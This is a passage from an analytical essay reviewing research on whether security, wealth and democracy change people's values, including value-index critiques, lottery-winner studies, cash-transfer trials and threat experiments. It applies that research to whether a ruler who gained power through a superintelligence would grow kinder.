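Sokolov mainly criticizes the index. Scores of 0.44 in Brazil and Vietnam are comparable only if people in both countries understand the questions in roughly the same way. Statisticians check this by testing for "measurement invariance". The weakest version requires the same questions to group together in every country. Stricter versions also require each question to have an equally strong link to the underlying value and the same baseline answer across countries.

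Alemán and Woods ran such tests in 2016 and concluded that most of the survey's value measures are comparable only among a few rich Western societies. Their tests covered only four of Welzel's ten groups of countries, and in three of those a single country represented the whole group. Sokolov tested all ten groups, using 99 countries, and the index failed even the weakest version of the test. In every group, at least one question had a loading that was negative, below 0.3 or indistinguishable from zero. Only the choice questions, about homosexuality, abortion and divorce, passed a stricter test that tolerates small differences.

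Welzel and Inglehart do not really dispute that the questions go together differently in different places, but they deny that it matters. In their view the index is "formative", meaning that it combines the twelve questions because the theory defines emancipative values that way, whether or not the answers correlate. The United Nations' human development index similarly combines income, schooling and life expectancy, and it would still be meaningful if the three were unrelated in some countries. Welzel and Inglehart judge their index instead by how well it predicts other things, such as democracy. In a reply that Rudnev published on his website (*Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, 2016), Welzel complains that scholars who insist on internal coherence throw out measures with powerful "external linkages".

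*Non-invariance?* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2023) later added a statistical argument that much of the apparent difference in meaning comes from the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends. If nearly everyone in a country says that homosexuality is never justifiable, the answers barely vary, so they can hardly correlate with anything else. The question would then seem to mean something different there, even though people had understood it perfectly well. *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues) called several of the key arguments conceptually and statistically incorrect. *Against the Mainstream* (Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert, 2023) defended the original position and offered a mathematical proof of the point about scales.

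The point about scales seems right, but a failed test can still reveal a real fault, and the external linkages have problems too. In *Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted*, Foa, Mounk and Klassen (2022) built 20,000 rival indices by drawing questions at random from a wider pool for each of Welzel's four groups. In the data available by 2013, when Welzel published his index, it correlated with democracy better than 99% of the rivals did. In data from after 2014, it did slightly worse than the average rival. Foa and colleagues conclude that Welzel had, perhaps without realising it, picked questions that happened to fit the democracies of the time.

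Carefully chosen questions should track democracy better than randomly drawn ones, particularly when the pool includes questions about adultery, soft drugs and whether competition is good, but that would not explain why the advantage disappeared in later data. The rival sets of questions also have a median correlation of 0.84 with the original, so the dispute is more about how closely the original set tracks democracy than about whether liberal values exist.

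When the indices are applied to a single ruler, the defence of them raises a bigger problem than the criticism. Sokolov reports that Welzel and Inglehart wrote in 2016 that they did not intend their indices to measure coherent personality traits, and that patterns of values emerge mainly, and sometimes only, in groups. If so, a country's high score may not reflect any single disposition in its citizens. The optimist's argument depends on such a disposition, because it concerns one person's character rather than a national average.

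### Whether values rose in less free countries

In a 2021 article, Welzel claims that emancipative values are rising in every region of the world, at different speeds. Foa and colleagues checked this using the 74 countries with at least fifteen years of survey data, which they split by whether Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, had rated them "free" in 1995. Scores rose in the free countries, but the average for the 29 others for which they list results went from 0.35 in the first survey after 1990 to 0.36 in the latest.

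Scores rose in 19 of the 29 countries, mostly by very little, and fell in eight. Colombia gained 0.14 and Brazil 0.09, while Bangladesh and Kyrgyzstan each lost 0.09. Still, the average rise of 0.01 over about a quarter of a century is an eighth of the amount one person's score changes when they reverse a single answer.

Welzel's charts look different because many of them estimate a country's past scores from its present ones instead of using the surveys year by year. If people in their fifties score lower than people in their twenties, he uses the difference to estimate how much less emancipative the country was thirty years earlier. This relies on the socialization hypothesis. But scores have also risen within each generation as it aged, at least in rich countries, so the age gap alone would make the past look too liberal. In the 2013 version he therefore subtracts a further amount for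 each decade he goes back. He starts from 0.05 and adjusts the amount to be larger for countries that score high today.

Foa and colleagues object that this second step builds the rise into the result. Even if the young and the old in a country gave exactly the same answers today, the method would place the country's past below its present and so show a rise. They show that Welzel's adjustment turns falling scores in Bangladesh, Pakistan and Turkey into rising ones. They also point to implausible estimates, in which attitudes grew more liberal in Germany in the 1930s, in Spain after Franco's victory and in Rwanda during the decade of the genocide, and present-day Saudi Arabia is more liberal than Sweden was between the world wars.

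The claim that the method would show a rise with any data is slightly overstated. It would show a fall if young people were much less emancipative than their elders. But young people score higher almost everywhere, so in practice the method nearly always shows a rise.

Welzel had defended the first step in a note to the 2021 article by appealing to the socialization hypothesis. In their 2022 reply, Welzel and colleagues repeat the cohort-based charts, which show increases in all culture zones since 1960. They also include a chart of averages from 1990 to 2019 for countries with at least fifteen years of data, and don't mention backward estimates for it. The averages rise both for countries that were democracies in 1995 and for those that were autocracies, though less steeply for the autocracies. Welzel and colleagues classify regimes differently from Foa and colleagues, so the two sides are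 partly describing different groups of countries.

The survey evidence favors Foa and colleagues. Welzel's own 2013 table already showed scores flat or falling in Russia, Turkey, Nigeria and China. An age gap also does not establish that a country has changed. If younger people have scored higher for decades and the average has barely moved, then either people became less emancipative as they aged, or events lowered every generation's scores about as fast as new generations raised the average. Either would count against the socialization hypothesis. Chavez (2026), in *Cohort Effects of Democratization on Diffuse Regime Support and Emancipative Values*, compared people who came of age before and after their countries became democratic, and could not establish that the differences in emancipative values between cohorts came from growing up under democracy.

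The choice of questions also affects the measured trend. With every country weighted equally, the average of the 20,000 rival indices rose only about half as much as Welzel's index between 1990 and 2020. When Foa and colleagues weighted countries by population, Welzel's index ended only marginally higher and the rivals did not rise.

### Countries moving apart

Both sides agree that scores rose faster in democracies than elsewhere, so the gap between democracies and other countries has widened. Sweden and China are an extreme example. China scored 0.43 in its first survey, around 1990, slightly above Sweden's 0.41 in the early 1980s. By 2005–07, Sweden led China by 0.41.

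Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, found the same tendency in World Values Survey data from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Countries had grown less alike, above all on tolerance and self-expression, and the main split was between rich Western countries and the rest. Neighbouring countries, however, had become more similar. If security alone drove values, countries should converge as they became comfortable, even if the poorer ones took longer.

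Welzel argues in his 2021 article that governments such as China's can slow the rise of emancipative values by promoting national pride and obedience, but that better living conditions will bring these values to the fore "sooner or later". He may be right, since people who grew up in the new prosperity are still a minority of Chinese adults. But Foa and colleagues report that China's score was 0.41 in its first survey and 0.39 in its latest, after some of the fastest economic growth in history.

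## Whether rising security causes the change in values

China became much richer without its people becoming more emancipative. Even where both wealth and tolerance rose, tolerance may have risen first. Ruck, Bentley and Lawson (2018), in *Religious change preceded economic change in the 20th century*, concluded that societies generally became less religious before they became richer, and that tolerance predicted later growth even better than secularization did. This counts against the view of Inglehart and his co-author Pippa Norris that people turn to religion for reassurance when their lives are in danger and need it less once they are safe.

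### A century of values from living people

The surveys began only in 1981, so Ruck and colleagues used people's decade of birth to stand for earlier periods, with respondents born in the 1930s representing the 1930s. They pooled World Values Survey and European Values Study interviews from 1990 to 2014, covering 109 countries, and got up to ten data points per country, one for each decade of the century.

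They then looked for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. One group measures secularization, meaning how little religion matters in a person's life. Another measures tolerance of divorce, abortion, homosexuality and suicide, so it resembles the choice questions in Welzel's index.

Finally, they checked whether each country's values predicted its later income, or the reverse. With a gap of twenty years, and leaving out the adjustments for country and language family, their results were:

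income now = 0.87 × (income then) + 0.28 × (secularization then)

secularization now = 0.97 × (secularization then) − 0.02 × (income then)

Income is in units of $10,000 per person at 1990 prices, and secularization is in standard deviations. Of two countries with the same income, the one that was a standard deviation more secular was about $2,800 per person richer twenty years later. The coefficient of past income on later secularization was −0.02, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers added tolerance to the equation predicting income, its coefficient was 0.32, and the coefficient of secularization fell to 0.01. They suggest that tolerant societies grew faster because more people, especially women, could take part in the economy.

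The fact that secularization came before economic growth does not show that it caused the growth. In a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Claims about secularization and economic growth* (2018), Ruck said he suspected that the link was "not directly causal". Something else could have driven both, with values changing sooner than incomes.

The method also assumes that the differences between generations last. Ruck and colleagues tested this in 79 countries, and in about 90% of them found no sign that the differences changed from one survey to the next. But this test cannot detect steady effects of aging. Suppose secularization rises by c for each later year of birth and falls by a for each year that a person ages. In any survey, people born a year apart will differ by c + a. Because this gap is the same in every survey, the data will pass the test, even though only c is a difference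 between generations. Aging of this kind would exaggerate the century's trend. It would have less effect on the timing of reversals, which Ruck and colleagues consider the clearest sign that values moved first.

I find two other problems more serious.

The reconstructed values change so smoothly that their past levels account for nearly all of their variation, leaving little for income to explain. The equations count against the idea that growth made people less religious, but they do not test whether it made people more tolerant, because each has either secularization or income as its outcome.

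Income is also an imperfect measure of security. People might feel safer because fewer children die or because a war has ended, well before they earn more. Norris and Inglehart tried to measure insecurity more directly in *Are High Levels of Existential Security Conducive to Secularization*, a general response to their critics. They used a survey of 55 nations from 2005–2007 and a Gallup poll of 132 nations from 2007, and again found that insecurity is associated with greater religiosity. Surveys from a single period cannot show which came first, so these results do not answer Ruck and colleagues.

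Studies that follow countries over time have produced mixed results on whether rising security makes them less religious. Molteni (2024) reviews several of them in *Rising Security and Religious Decline*. In a group of mostly Christian countries, van Ingen and Moor found that religiosity fell as incomes and life expectancy rose, though the spread of higher education predicted the fall best. Storm found no clear effect of economic growth in a small group of European countries after allowing for the passage of time, but church attendance fell as governments spent more on benefits. Molteni's earlier work found that development explained differences between countries but not changes within them. He concludes that the only well-established pattern is that safer countries are, on average, less religious at any given time.

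### When danger comes suddenly

Sudden disasters avoid part of this problem, because people's values do not cause earthquakes. Molteni describes a study in which Sibley and Bulbulia interviewed the same New Zealanders before and after an earthquake. Religious faith rose in the hardest-hit region and declined elsewhere. But young Americans' religiosity changed only modestly and briefly after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

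The pandemic threatened nearly everyone at once, and in Japan it came just after a round of the World Values Survey. In *Values in Crisis*, Akaliyski, Taniguchi and colleagues (2023) compared the 1,353 people who answered that survey in September 2019 with 3,000 others who answered similar questions in May 2020. Emancipative and secular values had both fallen substantially. They were still below their 2019 levels in April 2021, when the researchers questioned 1,882 of the 3,000 again. Such a fall within eight months conflicts with the socialization hypothesis that adults' values hardly change.

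The first group answered by post and the second online. Akaliyski and colleagues adjusted for differences between the samples, but some of the fall may still come from the change of method. That change would not easily explain why the fall was larger in the prefectures with worse outbreaks. People in greater distress also held more traditional values, but traditional people may have found the pandemic more distressing.

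Interviewing the same people before and after a shock is a better design, and its results look quite different. The World Values Survey's *COVID-19 Crisis Boosts Progressive Values Amidst Growing Pessimism* (2021) reports that a panel of 8,761 people in 24 countries became more progressive between early 2020 and November of that year. The European Values Study's *Values and CoronaVirus Crisis* reports that a Dutch panel's values were mostly the same in May 2020 as in 2017, although support for political institutions had risen. Korsunava's *Basic human values during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) reports mainly small, short-lived changes among people in Russia over four rounds of interviews from 2020 to 2022.

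The 24-country result is the opposite of what Inglehart's work on earlier crises would suggest. Perhaps lockdowns made freedom scarce as well as safety, so people came to value freedom more. This would fit the scarcity hypothesis, but so would the fall in Japan. Because the hypothesis can explain either result, neither gives it much support.

War is a harsher test of whether security changes values. *Nothing Ever Happened*, a study of Ukraine before and during the full-scale Russian invasion, combines national samples from the European Social Survey with repeated interviews of the same people. Trust in Ukrainian institutions jumped in 2022, but most of the increase had gone by late 2024. Attitudes to outsiders and most values were close to their pre-war levels, though people had become more attached to their own group and prayed a little more often.

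Individual Ukrainians, however, had changed considerably. Their answers before the war poorly predicted their answers during it, and on most questions about as many people moved up as down. Some of this movement is probably noise, since people do not always give the same answer twice. If the rest is real, even an extreme loss of security pushes different people in different directions, and a stable average is a poor guide to how any one person would respond.

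People may react differently to a war they only watch from abroad. Klymak and Vlandas (2023), in *Russia's invasion of Ukraine and European public opinion*, found that the invasion increased Europeans' support for democracy and freedom and improved their views of immigration. A threat from an autocracy may make people value what distinguishes them from it, a reaction that has little to do with feeling safe.

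### What danger does to concern for others

Most of these studies measure religion, tolerance or political attitudes, but a few come closer to measuring benevolence. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* compares city dwellers in 2018 and 2022, before and after the worst of the pandemic. Average scores for caring about people close to them fell by 0.10, and scores for universalism, which includes concern for people in general and for nature, fell by 0.15. Scores for tradition, conformity and security hardly changed. So these people seem to have become a little less concerned with others without becoming more conservative. The study has no comparison group that escaped the crises of those years, so other causes are possible.

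The evidence from war is mixed. In Ukraine, *Conflict and social capital* (2025) found less helpful behaviour in places with more recorded war events, but more of it among people who felt they had personally experienced more of the war. *Does war bring people together or drive them apart*, a review of research from several countries by the Stockholm Institute of Transition Economics, reports that war often makes people more willing to help members of their own group. Danger can therefore make people more generous, but towards a narrower group. Nobody has shown that safety simply reverses this, making people kinder to outsiders but less devoted to their own group. If it did, most of a ruler's subjects would benefit, because they are outside the ruler's own group.

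### Losing security and gaining it

Nearly all the shock studies are about people losing security, whereas a post-scarcity ruler gains it. The two effects need not be the same size. Molteni cites Storm's study of British households, in which people became less religious when their income rose but not more religious when it fell. Of the many misfortunes Molteni examined in British and German panels, only the death of a partner made people more religious, and the effect was small.

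These results concern ordinary changes in income and religious habits, so they may help the optimist less than they seem to. The effect of a gain in security probably also depends on how much danger there was to begin with. If intolerance rises in proportion to a person's yearly chance of ruin, cutting that chance from 20% to 10% would reduce intolerance ten times as much as cutting it from 1% to zero. Molteni's finding that development and religiosity are more closely related among the poorest countries than among the richest is consistent with something like this.

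A person who seizes power may well go through a dangerous period first, and could become more suspicious and more attached to loyal followers during it. The Ukrainian and Russian results give some reason to expect these changes to fade once the danger is over, which would return the ruler to roughly the values they had before the coup. To become kinder than they were before, the ruler would have to keep changing after this recovery, and studies of disasters cannot show whether people do.

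### Whether free institutions teach people to value freedom

Values might also depend more on political institutions than on safety. In Inglehart and Welzel's theory, values help to bring about democracy. Dahlum and Knutsen argue in *Democracy by demand* that the influence runs mostly from democracy to values.

They first reproduced the original result. Across 58 countries, high self-expression values in the early 1990s predicted more democracy about seven years later. But this result relied on a measure of democracy that multiplies ratings of political freedom by a score for controlling corruption. When they used the freedom ratings alone and a fuller set of control variables, the relationship was no longer significant. Teorell and Hadenius (2006) had already made a similar objection in *Democracy without Democratic Values*.

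Next, Dahlum and Knutsen compared each country with itself at different times. This removes the influence of anything fixed about a country, such as its colonial history. If values produce democracy, a country should tend to become freer after its people's values have changed. Before the adjustment for fixed differences between countries, moving from the bottom to the top of the values scale was associated with an increase of 0.32 on a democracy scale about one unit long. After the adjustment, the increase was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

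Dahlum and Knutsen did find an effect in the other direction, from democratic experience to values. Each additional year of democratic history raised a country's self-expression score by about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, so fifty years would add about 0.05. The current level of democracy had no reliable effect, which suggests that people need a long time to learn from it. West Germany fits this pattern, but it also became much richer after the Allies imposed democracy there, so its history can't show whether institutions or security changed people's values. In 1959–60, only 19% of West Germans said that most people can be trusted, while in 2013, 45% of Germans did. Rohrschneider's comparison of East and West German political elites, which Dahlum and Knutsen cite, is more useful because the two groups shared a pre-war culture. Only the western elites, who had lived with democratic institutions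 for years, came to accept democratic values.

All these estimates depend on filling gaps in the data. The comparison of each country with itself over time used 1,468 yearly observations from the 58 countries, but there had been only five survey waves, and many countries had missed some. A statistical model must therefore have supplied more than four-fifths of the values scores. When Dahlum and Knutsen tested the model on scores they already had, it reproduced them well, but it may still have smoothed over real changes between surveys.

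Welzel, Inglehart and Kruse (2016), in *Pitfalls in the Study of Democratization*, object to the method itself. They compare political change to an earthquake, in which demand for freedom builds slowly under an unchanged government until the regime suddenly falls. If values rise by 0.01 a year for thirty years and the regime falls in the thirtieth, values rise no faster in that year than in the 29 years when the regime survived. A regression that tests whether democracy follows each small rise in values could easily miss the connection.

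This is a reasonable objection to data covering about two decades. Over a longer period, comparing a country with itself should detect the pattern, because its values would be more liberal after the revolution than they were on average before it. Dahlum and Knutsen also ran a more direct test of the earthquake theory. Among autocracies, tension should be greatest where people have the most liberal values, so those countries should be the most likely to become democracies. They found no significant tendency for this to happen under any of three definitions of democracy. Few countries change regime in any given twenty years, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

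Dahlum and Knutsen doubt that values reliably produce democracy, and they have the stronger case. Their claim that democracy produces the values is weaker because it rests on the same incomplete data, but it deserves to be taken seriously. They think people learn tolerance by arguing with opponents, losing elections and having to compromise. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would do none of these things, and so would lose the experience that teaches self-restraint as well as escaping the institutions that limit power.

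A ruler who grew up in a democracy might keep what they learned there. The estimates measure the effect of additional years of democracy on a country, but not how quickly a person loses what they learned once they no longer have to compromise with anyone.

### How much of the causal claim survives

The best-supported claim is that danger can make people more religious and more attached to their own group, though the effect is usually small and short-lived. Growing up in safety also plausibly makes a generation more tolerant, but nobody has separated that effect from those of schooling and free institutions. The work of Ruck and colleagues casts doubt on the idea that economic growth weakened religion.

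It seems at least 80% likely that security has some effect on some values. That probability would be far too high for the claim that an already comfortable adult becomes more tolerant when made completely safe, because none of these studies observed anyone in that position.

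## What happens to the values of people given money

Lotteries suddenly enrich adults, many of whom were already comfortable. Prize sizes are random, so if winners of large prizes later hold different values from winners of small ones, the money is the likely cause. If the socialization hypothesis is right, the two groups' values should differ little, because adults mostly keep the values of their youth. An optimist about post-scarcity rulers should expect the big winners to become at least slightly kinder.

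### The Swedish lotteries

The best evidence comes from Sweden. *Pocketbook Politics* (Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues, 2024) used the records of four lotteries, covering more than 400,000 people who had won about a billion dollars between them. For the part of the study on attitudes, the national statistics agency surveyed people who had played Triss, a scratch-card game, or Kombi, a subscription lottery. The survey went out in the autumn of 2016, 5 to 22 years after their draws, and 3,362 people answered, 69% of those approached. The invitation did not mention lotteries, since thinking about their winnings might have influenced people's answers.

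The researchers compared Triss winners with others who had won the same type of prize in the same year under the same rules. They compared each big Kombi winner with non-winners of the same sex and age who had bought the same number of tickets. Most prizes were modest, so nearly all the information comes from the 662 prizes above $100,000. A $400,000 prize spread over twenty years roughly equals the difference in take-home pay between a Swedish doctor and nurse.

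The table gives the change for each $100,000 won, in standard deviations (SD). The standard error indicates how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance, and the last column is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

| Attitude | Change per $100,000 | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition to taxes on capital | +0.044 | 0.016 | +0.01 to +0.08 |
| Opposition to redistribution | −0.001 | 0.016 | −0.03 to +0.03 |
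| Self-serving moral views | +0.005 | 0.015 | −0.02 to +0.03 |
| Openness to immigration and foreign aid | −0.008 | 0.015 | −0.04 to +0.02 |
| Trust in other people | −0.008 | 0.016 | −0.04 to +0.02 |

Only the first change is distinguishable from zero. Winners turned against taxes on wealth, inheritance and real estate, which Sweden had abolished a decade earlier and might have brought back. Under the old wealth tax, someone who had won $100,000 would have owed up to $803 a year. Self-interest explains this well, especially since the effect seems to fade about as fast as winners spend the money. Brännlund and colleagues add that most of their other estimates lean slightly to the right, so there may be a broader shift too small to detect.

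They also mention earlier research on Swedish winners, which found that married winners keep most of the money for themselves. This is one of the few facts here about what winners did rather than what they said in a survey, though it doesn't quite measure benevolence.

### What the moral questions can rule out

The moral score combines seven questions adapted from the World Values Survey. Respondents judge how justifiable it is to claim sick pay while healthy, dodge fares, evade tax, buy services on the black market, pay for sex, drive drunk and speed. The questions mostly measure willingness to excuse selfish or reckless conduct. They measure little about tolerance and don't cover mercy or giving.

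The score understates any general change in strictness. A higher score means more self-serving views for a rich person, so the researchers reversed the two questions on sick pay and fares, offences that rich people have less reason to commit. Someone who became one point stricter about all seven acts would lose five points on the other five questions and gain two on these, for a net fall of three. But Brännlund and colleagues also examined the questions one at a time, and nearly all the effects were close to zero.

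The interval for the moral score is 0.005 ± 1.96 × 0.015, or −0.024 to +0.034 SD per $100,000. If the effect grows in proportion to the prize, as the researchers assume, the interval for a $500,000 prize is five times as wide, from about −0.12 to +0.17 SD. A winner who started in the middle of the population would move to about the 45th percentile of self-serving views at the low end of that interval, becoming more scrupulous, and to about the 57th at the high end. The study is consistent with either effect but rules out a large average change in either direction.

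The same arithmetic does not work for a ruler. For a fortune of a billion dollars, it gives an interval from −244 to +344 SD, but hardly anyone is more than four SD from the average on any measure. The effect therefore cannot stay proportional to the amount of money, and these data do not show what happens instead. It might level off, in which case half a million dollars may already produce most of the change that money can produce. Or people might start to change only once they are so rich that they no longer need anyone's cooperation, and no Swedish winner came near that point.

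There is slight evidence that the effect of winnings levels off as they grow. In 2006, Doherty, Gerber and Green published a survey of about 340 American lottery winners, most of whose individual prizes exceeded $1 million. These winners, too, were more hostile to inheritance taxes, but their other economic views hardly differed. In a rough comparison within that survey, Brännlund and colleagues found that support for abolishing the tax rose by 0.3 percentage points for each $100,000 won among people who had won alone, and by 2.3 points among people who had shared smaller prizes. The second figure is very imprecise, and both concern a tax rather than kindness.

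Another difficulty is that lottery money runs out. Ten years after a win, only about 20% of the prize still appeared in Sweden's wealth register, although the register misses things like cars and home improvements. A ruler's wealth would not run out, so recent winners are probably a better guide. Those who had won since 2005 moved 0.037 SD towards self-serving moral views per $100,000, while earlier winners moved 0.021 SD the other way. The split by income before the win was similar, with people above the median moving 0.023 SD towards self-serving views and people below it moving 0.018 SD away.

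Both differences are barely statistically significant, and the researchers made 35 such comparisons, of which one or two would pass that test by chance. The results therefore don't show that lasting wealth corrupts people who are already well off. Still, the optimist's argument depends on wealth improving such people's values, and these estimates are in the opposite direction.

Powdthavee and Oswald (2014), in *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?*, found much larger political effects in Britain. They used an annual survey of the same people to compare each person's views after larger and smaller wins. After larger wins, people were more likely to switch from Labour to the Conservatives, and more inclined to think that ordinary people already get a fair share of the country's wealth. But the data contain only 541 wins above £500, and most seem to have been no more than a few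 thousand pounds. Scaled up, the result implies a rightward shift of about 1.5 SD per $100,000, nearly seventy times the Swedish estimate. An effect that large is not believable, though the direction is, since the Swedish and American winners also moved towards views that suit the rich.

### How wealth might change what people excuse

The Swedish moral questions were meant to test a theory that wealth can make people's morals worse. Östling (2009), in *Economic Influences on Moral Values*, starts from the idea that people feel uncomfortable doing things they think are wrong, and can reduce the discomfort by deciding that the act is not so wrong.

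In a simplified version of his model, μ is how wrong someone originally thinks an act is, x is how much of it they do, and m is how wrong they let themselves think it is. They bear two costs: discomfort, m·x, and the strain of deceiving themselves, φ(μ − m)², where φ measures how hard they find self-deception. The total is smallest when

m = μ − x/(2φ)

or zero, if this would be negative. Suppose μ is 5 and φ is 1. Someone who commits the act twice will rate its wrongness at 4, and someone who commits it ten times will see nothing wrong with it.

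Wealth changes how people judge an act by changing how often they do it. People who get richer do more of the things that money makes easier, and so they excuse those things more. They do less of what they did only because they were short of money, such as dodging fares, and so they condemn it more.

The second half of this theory supports Davidson's hope that a ruler who has everything would behave better. Threatening people to get their property is like dodging fares, and a ruler who no longer needed to do it might come to sincerely disapprove of it. But a ruler who enjoys humiliating people would have more opportunity to do so, and on Östling's account would gradually stop thinking it wrong. Whether the ruler's morals improved would depend on which of these wrongs the ruler had been committing or wanted to commit.

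The Swedish winners showed no sign of excusing more wrongdoing. That counts somewhat against the theory, but a prize of a few hundred thousand dollars gives people only a few new ways to do wrong, far fewer than unchecked power does.

Money could also leave people's values unchanged but make them act on those values more. In *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Behavior*, Enke, Polborn and Wu propose that as voters' incomes rise, they give more weight to their values relative to their material interests. In two American datasets, rich people with liberal moral views were considerably more likely to vote against their economic interests than poor people with conservative ones. If the same applied to rulers, wealth would make a generous ruler give more and a fanatical one persecute more thoroughly.

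### Money for people who were poor

Sweden already gives its citizens health care, pensions and help when they lose their jobs, so a lottery prize there may add comfort without adding much security. If so, money should change values more among people who have little comfort or security.

OpenResearch's *Key Findings* describes a trial in the United States that could show what happens to people's values when they are given money. For three years, 1,000 low-income adults chosen at random from 3,000 participants received $1,000 a month from nonprofit organisations, while the other 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison. According to the trial's plan, *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*, participants were between 21 and 40 when they joined and had household incomes of at most three times the official poverty line.

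An extra $12,000 a year for three years hardly changed recipients' voting, party loyalty, policy opinions, trust in institutions or support for democracy. The policy questions in the plan included same-sex marriage, abortion and immigration, so they are much closer to Welzel's emancipative values than the Swedish moral questions are. The plan measured support for democracy partly with the World Values Survey's question about strong leaders. So the money did not make recipients noticeably more liberal or more opposed to unchecked rule.

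One encouraging result was that recipients' warmth towards other racial groups rose by about 2 points on a "feelings thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Their warmth towards their own group rose by about the same amount, so they did not become more attached to it at the expense of others, as people sometimes do in wartime. Recipients also felt warmer towards their state's governor, who had nothing to do with the payments. OpenResearch suggests that the money simply put people in a better mood.

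Two points is very little, and a good mood is a weaker protection than a change in values because one bad day can reverse it, though a ruler who is in a good mood for centuries might still be preferable to one who is not. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* also reports some evidence that the recipients came to see work as more important, even as a condition for receiving government help, so they did not become more indulgent in every way.

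The trial is an imperfect test of security because recipients knew that the payments would stop after three years, and someone who will be poor again in eighteen months cannot take survival for granted. The plan lists the known end date as a limitation.

A legal title to one's home lasts longer. In 2007, Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky compared Argentine squatters who had received title to their land with others who had not, for reasons unrelated to the squatters themselves. Those with title trusted other people more, as an optimist would hope. But they were also more likely to think that people can succeed without the support of a large group and that money matters for happiness. Inglehart's scarcity hypothesis predicts the opposite result for money, that people who gain economic security will care less about it.

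Brännlund and colleagues asked about the same three beliefs and found no effect on any of them. Perhaps a land title changes a squatter's life more than a prize changes a Swede's. Or becoming an owner may give the squatter an interest in thinking well of markets. Neither study can separate these explanations.

Children may respond more than adults. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* examines families who received regular, unconditional payments from a casino on a Native American reservation. The payments did not change how often the parents voted, but children who had grown up in the poorer families became more likely to vote as adults. This fits the socialization hypothesis, although voting more often is not the same as being kinder. In Sweden, where fewer children grow up in hardship, a parent's lottery prize had no detectable effect on whether the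 children later voted.

### Whether the winners were secure already

Defenders of the scarcity hypothesis can fairly reply that the Swedish lottery winners were already secure. But that gives little support to the hope that security would make a ruler kinder, because anyone in a position to take control of a superintelligence has probably been comfortable for years, and so is much more like a Swedish winner than an Argentine squatter.

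A better defence of Herd's case is that it depends on a ruler whom nothing can threaten, and no prize cures every illness, stops ageing or removes rivals. The winners still had to obey the law and get along with their neighbours. So these studies are much better evidence about the effects of having plenty than of being safe, and they are no evidence about the effects of power.

The defence is weaker than it seems in the case of rivals, though. Removing a ruler's rivals might well end the cruelty that comes from fearing them, but it would only give the ruler a kind of safety that millions of people have always had. An ordinary Swede, for example, has no coup, generals or successor to fear. Many people with this safety are kind, and many are petty, greedy or indifferent to strangers. Freedom from illness and ageing would be new, and nobody has data on how it would affect a person's values.

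The optimist can also argue that 22 years is too short. If permanent plenty would eventually make a person one SD more scrupulous, then under the 1% model of slow change they would have improved by 1 − 0.99¹², or about 0.11 SD, after twelve years. The Swedish interval for a $500,000 prize includes improvements of up to 0.12 SD, so the result is compatible with slow progress of this kind, and equally with a decline at the same speed.

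## Laboratory studies of felt safety and secure power

In *Superheroes for change*, Napier, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked some participants to imagine having a superpower that made them invulnerable to harm and others to imagine being able to fly. This is probably the closest any experiment has come to Herd's idea of a person with nothing to fear.

### Imagining invulnerability

According to Pacific Standard's *How Fear of a Physical Threat Can Foster Social Conservatism*, the first of the two experiments had 145 participants from a university's online pool, two-thirds of them women. Participants imagined being either invulnerable or able to fly and wrote a few sentences about how the power felt. They then gave their political party and rated how liberal or conservative they were on social issues and on economic issues. Republicans who had imagined being invulnerable rated themselves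 as less socially conservative than those who had imagined flying, and the gap between Republicans and Democrats on social issues was less than half as wide in the invulnerable group. Democrats' social views and both parties' economic views did not differ between the groups.

In the second experiment, 128 people read the same stories and then responded to four statements about social change and inequality. Hot Air (2017) gives two of the statements, one about reluctance to make large changes to the social order and one about whether it is okay for some groups to have more of a chance in life than others. Conservatives who imagined being invulnerable were less resistant to change, but their acceptance of inequality did not reliably fall. Liberals' responses again stayed the same.

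Flying is also a pleasant fantasy, so a good mood does not easily explain the difference, though it might explain the warmer feelings of people who received monthly cash. If a few minutes of imagining safety can shift an adult's social views, those views are less fixed than the socialization hypothesis implies.

The answers that stayed the same matter more for the question of benevolence, though. The statement about unequal chances is the most relevant to what people owe one another, and imagined safety did not reliably change responses to it. Going by these results, invulnerability would not make a ruler who already held liberal social views any kinder.

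The samples were also small. If Republicans made up a third of the first experiment, only about 24 of them imagined each power. With groups of that size, a difference has to be nearly 0.6 SD to be statistically significant, so a significant result probably overestimates the true difference. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication.

### The record of earlier research on threat

Napier and colleagues started from research linking threat to conservatism and reasoned that safety should have the opposite effect. Some of the best-known research on threat has since held up badly.

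Much of the laboratory research concerns reminders of death. According to terror management theory, people cope with the fear of dying by holding more tightly to the values of their own culture. In a typical experiment, half the participants write about their own death and the other half about toothache, and then everyone rates essays that praise or criticize their country. A 2010 review of 277 such studies found an average correlation of 0.35 between the reminder and the response. In *Are we truly special and unique?* (2019), Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues reanalysed the same studies. They found signs that researchers had selectively published favourable results, and put the corrected average at 0.22.

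They also repeated an influential experiment in which people who had written about death gave higher ratings to an essay describing humans as distinct from animals. The original comparison, of 20 people, found a difference of 1.13 SD. The repeat, with 128 students, found a difference of 0.09 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Sætrevik and Sjåstad (2022), in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, tested 101 Norwegian students and 784 Americans after publicly registering their predictions and methods of analysis. Death reminders did not make either group more patriotic, or change the Norwegians' support for democratic values after a terrorist attack. The reminders also had no effect on generosity in either group. The Norwegian experiment measured generosity by asking people how they would share an imaginary lottery prize with others who were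 closer to them or more distant. If half of the Americans wrote about death, the second experiment would usually have detected a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

This matters for Herd's argument because he lists death among the things that have made past rulers behave badly. If thinking about death made people noticeably more hostile or less generous, that would be a reason to expect an ageless ruler to be nicer. The better experiments don't provide that reason, but they don't rule out a nicer ageless ruler either. They compare people who were reminded of death with people who wrote about toothache, and both groups were mortal. That is a much smaller difference than the one between a mortal ruler and an immortal one.
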